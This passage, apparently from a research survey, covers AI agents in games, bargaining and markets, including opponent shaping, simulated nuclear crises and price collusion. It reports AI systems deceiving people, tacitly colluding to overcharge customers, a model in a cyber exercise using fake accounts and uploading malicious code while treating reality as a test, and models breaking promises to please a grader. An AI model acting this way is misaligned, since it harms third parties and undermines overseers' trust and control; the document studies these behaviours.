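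This seems to conflict with the poker results, especially for GPT-5.4, which did well here but lost 17.8 bb/100 at hold'em. The main reason is probably that the solved games are small, while a hand of no-limit hold'em can have four rounds of betting with 200 big blinds at stake, and errors in early rounds carry over into later ones. Even within GENSTRAT, the frontier models' share of faultless decisions fell from 98% in the easiest third of the games to 93% in the hardest third, and only two of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough to score.

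The average result of the matches against the equilibrium is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to +0.28 chips per deal. That interval includes a loss of 0.18 chips per deal, and GPT-5.4 lost 0.18 big blinds per hand at hold'em. The units are not strictly comparable, but a player who appears to break even in matches like these can still have a weakness that matters over thousands of hands. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra at hold'em.

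The two studies agree on mixing. When Shadarevian and colleagues repeated the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium mixes, GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of those situations. This lack of variation matters little in these small games. If Astra played perfectly everywhere else, an opponent playing a best response could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from it.

GENSTRAT's matches last a single deal and the models have no memory of earlier ones, so the ranking provides little evidence of how well they learn an opponent's way of playing. In a separate experiment, models played against fixed programs in five solved games and were scored from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it could read the opposing program and 0.81 when it could not.

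### Tournaments

Longer matches give agents more room to adapt. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play hold'em at ten-seat tables, in games of 100 hands with chips carried over from hand to hand. GPT-5.2 came first, but no model dominated, and both cautious and aggressive styles did well. When Vals AI replayed the same deals with different seatings, one model that had won in one seating went out early in another. A single game of 100 hands is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model plays.

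Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind helped to launch, added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, villagers try to identify the werewolves among them through discussion. The game tests both lying and detecting lies in conversation, whereas two-player poker tests them only through bets. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. The poker event was a two-player no-limit hold'em knockout among the top eight models. Kelly's announcement came out before the final on 4 February, so it doesn't name a winner.

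The MindGames competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference drew 944 agents from 76 teams. One track combined three games: Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields; a three-player prisoner's dilemma with messages; and Codenames, in which teammates communicate through one-word clues. The other track was Secret Mafia, which resembles Werewolf. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) gives the final standings.

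| Track | Models allowed | Winner | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three games | Open-weight, under 9 billion parameters | In2AI | 34.2 |
| Three games | Any | In2AI | 38.0 |
| Secret Mafia | Open-weight, under 9 billion parameters | RLGaming | 27.2 |
| Secret Mafia | Any | Phoebus | 13.9 |

In2AI won both divisions with the same model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the games by reinforcement learning. It finished ahead of agents that prompted GPT-5, so training on a game can make up for a large difference in model size. Another team's Secret Mafia agent went from winning 25% of its games to 16.7% when the team added a memory and deduction layer without training. The same design won 45% after the team fine-tuned it on a stronger model's play.

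The Secret Mafia standings are weak evidence of skill at deception or deduction. RLGaming's winning agent made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made at least one invalid move in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12. Wang and colleagues conclude that this ranking mostly measures which agents survived other agents' errors. They suggest interpreting any ranking this way if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before reaching half the normal length.

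### How rankings mislead

Even with luck and invalid moves under control, a ranking can give the wrong impression for several reasons:

- **The field.** A sound strategy can lose to a particular mix of opponents. In one GENSTRAT game, GPT-6 Astra bluffed at times, as the equilibrium does, but Llama 3.3 called every time and won six chips from each bluff. Astra did worse than average in that game, although it came first overall.
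- **The scoring rule.** When Shadarevian and colleagues counted wins instead of chips, the new order had a correlation of only 0.77 with the old one. An agent can win many small pots and lose a few large ones.
- **The settings.** GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI with extra-high reasoning and 57.5 without reasoning. A model's name alone doesn't identify what an evaluator tested.
- **The roles.** The mafia had a clear advantage in Secret Mafia. One team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its rate as mafia was already around 90%. A single average would hide where the agent was weak.
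- **Silent repairs.** Substitute moves can pass for strategy, as in the bluffing study by Pechon-Elkins and Chun. The prisoner's dilemma in MindGames recorded no errors at all, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation.

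## Bargaining, crises and collusion when interests partly conflict

When two sides' interests partly conflict, a war or a failed sale destroys value they could have shared. A better model of the other side affects both how much value they destroy and how they divide the rest.

### How private information leads to costly conflict

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1. The proposer makes one offer, and the responder either accepts it or fights. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize. A weak responder wins with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.6. The expected payoff from fighting is therefore 0.2 for a weak responder and 0.5 for a strong one, and each accepts any offer of at least that much.

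Offering 0.5 always avoids a fight and leaves the proposer with 0.5. If the proposer offers 0.2, a weak responder accepts, leaving the proposer with 0.8, but a strong responder fights, which is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the proposer. If *p* is the probability that the responder is weak, the low offer earns 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0.5 when *p* is above 0.4. When *p* is 0.5, the proposer therefore makes the low offer and half of all disputes end in a fight, although both sides know that fighting wastes 0.2 of the prize.

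A strong responder could announce its strength, but a weak one would make the same announcement to be offered 0.5 instead of 0.2, so the proposer has no reason to believe it. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it, can lead rational states into a war that leaves both worse off. His other main explanation was that states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

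Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for trade in 1983. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. No voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without money from outside. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 1/4 above the seller's. It achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade.

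The next table shows how the dispute over the prize changes as the proposer gets better at judging the responder's strength. The middle row in each group assumes that the proposer judges correctly 80% of the time.

| Share of weak responders | Proposer's judgement | Chance of a fight | Proposer's average | Weak responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 80% accurate | 10% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
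| 50% | Perfect | 0% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 30% | None | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 80% accurate | 14% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 30% | Perfect | 0% | 0.59 | 0.20 |

A strong responder averages 0.5 in every row. When half of the responders are weak, better judgement mostly prevents fights. When only 30% are weak, the uninformed proposer offers everyone 0.5, and a fairly good model causes fights by making the proposer confident enough to try the low offer. Perfect knowledge prevents every fight, but the proposer then takes the whole benefit of peace, leaving weak responders with no more than they would get by fighting.

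### Shaping what the other agent learns

The proposer takes the responder's behaviour as given. If the other agent is still learning, an agent can also influence what it learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the other agent stayed the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own, and takes into account how its own policy will affect that step:

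θ<sub>1</sub> ← θ<sub>1</sub> + δ∇<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + δη(∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup>∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>

Here θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the numbers that define the two agents' policies, *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> are their long-run payoffs, and δ and η are the sizes of their learning steps. ∇<sub>1</sub> and ∇<sub>2</sub> are the rates of change as θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> vary. The δ∇<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> term is ordinary learning. The last term is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, multiplied by how far agent 1 can steer agent 2's learning in that direction.

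Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting therefore always gains an agent one point in the current round, and the other agent's cooperation is always worth two points to it. Suppose agent 1 is more likely to cooperate, by an amount *r*, after a round in which agent 2 cooperated. Agent 2 then loses one point now by cooperating but gains about 2*r* in the next round, so it benefits once *r* is a little above one half. An ordinary learner ignores how its policy affects the other agent's learning, but the last term in LOLA's formula rewards agent 1 for raising *r*.

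Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round because they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than agents in pairs of ordinary learners, but the LOLA agent gained more.

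These agents had exact access to each other's policies. In a harder game, where each agent could collect coins of its own colour or the other's, LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

*COLA* (2022) identifies another weakness. When two LOLA agents play each other, each assumes the other is an ordinary learner, so it tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. The agents can therefore move away from stable outcomes where they should stay. *LOQA* (2024) lists several proposed fixes, including one that combines LOLA with a more stable method and has strong convergence guarantees.

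### Shaping between language models

LOLA's formula is impractical for language models, so Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used trial and error instead in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, played repeated games in blocks of five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the opponent, updated its policy by reinforcement learning after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only at the end of the block, aiming to maximize its total reward, and its prompt included a count of all earlier outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn which behaviour led the opponent to play in ways that earned the shaper more reward later.

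The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
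| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can get a smaller, certain reward by hunting hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, while the shaper consistently led its opponent to the better outcome. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The same training method produced cooperation or exploitation, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

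The exploitation results partly reflect how badly the opponent learned. It could have earned at least 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and an average of zero in matching pennies by playing at random. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which chose between two actions and couldn't send messages. Most deployed language models don't update their weights after each encounter. The risk is greater for systems that keep training on their own interactions, because a counterpart can influence what they learn just by interacting with them.

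### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied conflict between language models that could announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, then chose a public signal and an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

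Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn. Neither side could therefore use a signal to warn or mislead its opponent before the move it described, but both could use signals to build a reputation. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

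Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At levels from 200 to 500, which include the first use of nuclear weapons at 450, it went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. The next table leaves out games in which a model played itself. Forecast error is the average distance between the predicted and actual action in games without a deadline.

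| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 |

The models described each other in detail but often misread each other's motives. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude's actions kept going beyond its signals and attributed this to poor self-knowledge, although Claude's private reasoning described it as deliberate. Claude and Gemini learned that GPT-5.2 usually held back, so they were unprepared when it escalated sharply after a deadline made its defeat certain. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to total victory and interpreted an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

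Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

### What the crisis games can and cannot show

The rules explain part of this escalation. Territory shifts towards whichever side acts at the higher level, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game, so conceding tends to lose territory. The two sides also cannot end the crisis by agreeing to a settlement, because a game ends only with a decisive victory, a surrender, mutual destruction or the expiry of time. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether these models would find a peaceful bargain if one were available.

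The leaders' descriptions may also have influenced the models. One leader was described as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, which resembles the erratic strategy Payne attributes to Gemini. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style. The descriptions therefore probably did not cause the differences between models, but they could still have made all the models escalate more.

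Some of Payne's conclusions rest on very few games. He argues that high mutual credibility can speed up conflict, because Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 was equally credible in its game against itself, which lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. He also notes that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

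Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that the scenarios were extreme and that a defence ministry would presumably use more capable models than some of those tested. The simulation also had no human players for comparison. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, so the tendency is not limited to the rules of his simulation. The most useful finding for safety testing is that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the situation, so an evaluator who had seen only games without deadlines would have predicted its behaviour badly.

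### Agents that trade on people's behalf

Most bargaining by AI agents will be over ordinary purchases. For a week in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold real goods for employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

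Claude agents in an Anthropic marketplace experiment closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Some people had Opus, the stronger model, as their agent, and others had Haiku. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Opus completed about two more deals per person on average. It earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45, each more than a tenth of the average price. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

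This is what the bargaining example would suggest. A weak responder that accepts 0.2 has no reason to regret the deal, since fighting would have earned it no more. It would have to see what others received to know that it could have had 0.5. Similarly, someone whose agent sells a bicycle for an acceptable price doesn't see the higher price a better agent would have obtained. But the experiment doesn't show why Opus did better. It may have judged the other side's limits more accurately, argued more persuasively or opened with bolder offers.

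According to 4o4 AI's *Anthropic created a test marketplace for agent-on-agent commerce*, Anthropic described the project as a pilot with a self-selected group of participants. The traders were also colleagues, who may bargain less hard than strangers. Still, the gap between the agents fits the results of Shadarevian et al., whose card-game rankings carried over to a market and a negotiation.

### High prices without an agreement

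Two competing sellers also have partly shared interests. Both earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. In a market, the reciprocity that counts as a success for LOLA can help sellers overcharge their customers, who are not players in the game.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer program. With a production cost of 1, ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

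Prices settled above the competitive level under both instructions tested. The average was 1.69 when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were substantially higher, and profits were close to those of a monopoly, when the instructions instead repeated the importance of profit. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused wording and found an average price of 1.79, so the effect was not limited to older models.

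To find out why the agents avoided undercutting, Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. This increased the agent's prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents' written concerns therefore influenced their prices, although the experiment also erased some of their other notes.

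The agents punished price cuts only mildly. With the profit-focused wording, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. When the two sellers had different instructions, the one with the undercutting hint charged less and earned more. High prices therefore seem to depend on both agents being reluctant to compete, rather than on a threat strong enough to stop a determined rival.

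The way a company deploys a model also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a tougher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and prices normally fall to cost. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Agents that received a summary of their own profits and only periodically chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, moved towards competitive prices. In some markets with both kinds of agent, one repeatedly posted a high price and the other charged just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

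Programs other than language models can also keep prices high. Most of the standard learning algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested ended up near the competitive price, but one called UCB stayed close to the maximum price when it played itself. Agents can also collude by dividing the market between them, as language models that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

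### Verifiable disclosure

A strong responder that can prove its strength could avoid a fight. In the bargaining example, however, it has little reason to do so, because the proposer would then offer 0.5, the same as fighting is worth. If strong responders reveal themselves anyway, the proposer can infer that those who stay silent are weak and offer them 0.2. Disclosure therefore prevents fights but can leave weak responders worse off, such as those who would otherwise have received 0.5. Some facts also lose their value once revealed. For example, a state that proves its strength by showing where its weapons are makes them easier to destroy.

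The owner of an AI agent could disclose its model and instructions, while a human negotiator has nothing equivalent to disclose. But this information doesn't reliably show how the agent will behave. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors also need to know how a company has deployed a model, because the same model can produce competitive or high prices. Disclosure between sellers can even make the problem worse, since the set-up that kept prices high included a detailed record of rivals' prices.

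### Credible commitments

The proposer could give strong responders a reason to prove their strength if it promised 0.55 to those who do. It would keep 0.45, compared with 0.3 from a fight. But once it has seen the proof, it can keep more by offering only 0.5, so the promise works only if the proposer cannot break it.

Software might make such promises easier to keep. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance by cooperating only with an exact copy of themselves. This is harder with language models, because the other side would have to verify which model is running and that its owner can't replace or override it. Even then, the model's behaviour would be hard to predict from its weights.

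Commitments can also cause conflict. If the proposer binds itself to offer no more than 0.2 and a weak responder binds itself to accept no less than 0.4, they will fight, although both would have preferred many possible divisions to fighting. Opponents can also exploit a commitment to restraint. GPT-5.2 lost every crisis game that had no deadline, partly because the other models had learned that it was unlikely to respond in kind.

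### Mediators

A mediator can hear each side in private and then propose a division. If it cannot check the responder's claims, it can prevent every fight only by offering weak and strong responders the same share, since weak ones would otherwise claim to be strong. That share must be at least 0.5. When half of the responders are weak, the proposer would earn 0.5 through the mediator but 0.55 from making its own low offer, so it would refuse mediation unless someone could require it to take part or compensate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem sets a similar limit in trade, where even an honest mediator can't secure every worthwhile sale without a subsidy.

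Mediators are more effective when the main problem is coordination. For Monica and Gary, a coin toss between the film and the football game is enough, because neither gains by ignoring the result. A mediator that holds private information must also keep it secret, since a buyer who learned the seller's lowest acceptable price could take the whole gain from the trade. In a market, an intermediary that helps competing sellers coordinate can act as a cartel organizer. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's warning against adopting a pricing algorithm on the understanding that competitors will also use it and that it will help stabilize prices.

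## Deception, manipulation and beliefs about being tested

If a house seller promises to repair the roof but doesn't intend to, the seller gains from the buyer's false belief. A poker player who bets with a jack also tries to mislead, but few people would call that wrong.

Some strategic play only hides information. When player 1 in Kuhn poker checks with every card, the check reveals nothing about the card, and player 2's belief stays accurate. A bluff goes further by making a weak hand look strong, but both players have accepted rules that allow it. The main safety concern is an AI agent that deliberately causes a false belief in someone who, like the house buyer, has not agreed to be misled.

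### A formal definition

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that depends only on how agents behave. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent S intends to cause another agent T's decision if S chose its policy to bring about that decision. In that case, S would be willing to act differently if T were certain to make the same decision anyway.

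In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and would get 1 by retreating. The target holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, so the weak signaller has deceived it.

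A successful poker bluff also fits the definition. Suppose player 1 bets with a jack and player 2 folds a queen. Player 2 would fold if they knew player 1 had the king and call if they knew it was the jack, so by this definition player 2 believes that player 1 has the king. Player 1 knows this is false and bet to cause the fold. Yet at equilibrium, player 2 correctly gives the jack a probability of 1/4. The definition treats belief as all or nothing, so it attributes a false belief to player 2, who is only 75% sure that player 1 has the king.

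The seller's promise also fits the definition. The buyer pays as if the repair were certain and would have paid less otherwise, and the seller made the promise to get the higher price. If the seller had meant to repair the roof and later changed their mind, the promise would not have been deceptive, although the buyer would be just as badly off. The definition doesn't mention consent, so an evaluator who wants to distinguish the bluff from the false promise also has to ask what rules the parties accepted.

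*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception more broadly, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the deceiver to hold any particular belief, and the paper gives Cicero as an example. Cicero based its messages on the orders it intended to give but could change its plan later, so whether it deceived its allies depends partly on the definition.

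### Language models in a game of conspiracy

Blood on the Clocktower is a hidden-role game similar to Werewolf. The evil players, led by the Demon, know who their teammates are, but the good players don't know who is on which side. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one language model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) did best, rating about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them.

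In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power worked even after death, suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and a good player then used a power to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

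The trick worked because the accusation was true, so checking it could not expose the lie. Suppose the good players initially think the Investigator's claim has a 50% chance of being true, and they expect a real Investigator to accuse an evil player 90% of the time and a Demon to accuse a teammate 5% of the time. Confirming the accusation then raises that probability to 95%. If they expected Demons to accuse teammates half the time, it would rise only to 64%.

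In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil, and the good team had correctly accused the Demon. One evil player would secretly become the new Demon when he died. She joined the accusers and proposed that, if the game continued after his execution, they should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, whose execution would make evil win at once. The Saint agreed anyway, apparently expecting the Demon's execution to end the game.

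Patel chose these games as examples, so they don't show how often models play this well. Teammates were also copies of the same model, which may coordinate more easily than different models would. The rating combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception.

### Deceiving and detecting

Separate results for each role can help distinguish the two skills. In Clocktower Radio, a hobby league for the same game, Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil. MiMo-V2.5-Pro had almost the same overall rating but won 88% as good and 58% as evil. They had played only 34 and 26 matches respectively, so the differences in either role could be due to chance. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf league that also rates models by role. GPT-5 ranked first overall.

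A model that wins more often in the evil role may not be better at deceiving than at detecting deception, because the rules may favour that side. In the Secret Mafia contest, for example, the mafia had a clear advantage. Skill also varies between games. *The Better Angels of Our Machines* describes a tournament in which DeepSeek's v4-flash won Mafia and GPT-5.5 won poker.

### Causing beliefs by acting

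An agent can create a false belief without saying anything. To make Anne think the keys are in a drawer, it can let her see them there, send her out and then move them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this ability by giving six language models goals about what simulated characters should believe. Some goals concerned what one character should believe about another's beliefs. The models could move characters and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change an object's state.

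The study included 600 tasks and a baseline from 40 people. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to outperform the people. The table covers the 440 tasks that required at least one false belief. In the question version, the model only had to read a story in which the goal had already been achieved and say what each character believed.

| Model | Achieved the goal by acting | Answered all the questions |
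|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Three of these models could usually identify what the characters believed but were much worse at producing those beliefs. A test based only on questions would not have shown GPT-5's lead.

All the models did better when the goal involved only true beliefs, though the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. Slater and colleagues consider the gap a positive sign for safety, but it probably reflects difficulty more than reluctance to deceive. Causing a false belief is harder because the agent has to control what a character does not see. The characters obeyed every instruction to move, which real people might not do.

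### Whether game deception predicts deception in deployment

To win at Clocktower, a model has to keep its story consistent and predict what others will infer, and these abilities would also help it mislead a user. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title as Park and colleagues' paper, argues that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training can create this incentive because it produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly lie to get them.

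In a game, the model has a reason to lie and its opponents expect it to. Winning therefore shows what the model can do, but not whether it would deceive someone who trusted it. Slater and colleagues make the same point about their tasks, which assigned models the goal of causing false beliefs.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides more direct evidence. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer, who had not agreed to take part, to approve malicious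 code.

Anthropic also recreated incidents of this kind in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, the model reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. This suggests that the risk comes partly from skill at lying and partly from the possibility that a model will fail to notice, or refuse to accept, that its situation is real.

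### "Is this a test?" as a hidden fact

A model under test may not know whether its surroundings are real, so this is hidden information, much like an opponent's card. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of value from finishing a task, and a harmful step towards finishing it would do 40 units of damage in real surroundings but none in a simulation. An agent that weighs the gain against the expected damage will take the step if it thinks the likelihood that its surroundings are real is below 1/40, or 2.5%.

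In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

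Anthropic's researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It often took signs that the systems were real as proof of an elaborate simulation. If a simulation would produce exactly the same evidence as the real world, the likelihoods cancel out in Bayes' rule, so no observation can change the agent's belief about whether it is in one.

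At one point in a replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. In the example above, an agent would stop at 5% but go ahead at 2%.

Other replays tested whether evidence that the target was real would change the model's actions. When stronger evidence was added just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

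Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, because it would have acted differently if it had clearly observed that it wasn't. But the definition doesn't show whether the model formed that belief in good faith. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic also said that its first report, in July, had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs.

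Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it believed it was authorised to act. In replays it usually said that its target was a real company, but in 75% of answers it also said that it had authorisation. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, whereas a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it acted against the target from 69% to 23%.

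### What the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and the model can form a belief about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to get high scores behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other read the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

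They measure such differences as a gap in log odds:

Δ = log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] − log[*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)]

Here *p* and *q* are the rates at which the two copies choose an action, in this case breaking the promise. The table applies this to two stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
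|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later model's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, on average, for harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks in code. They tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership, and in short coding tasks it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The results come mainly from coding and don't show how o3 behaved after safety training.

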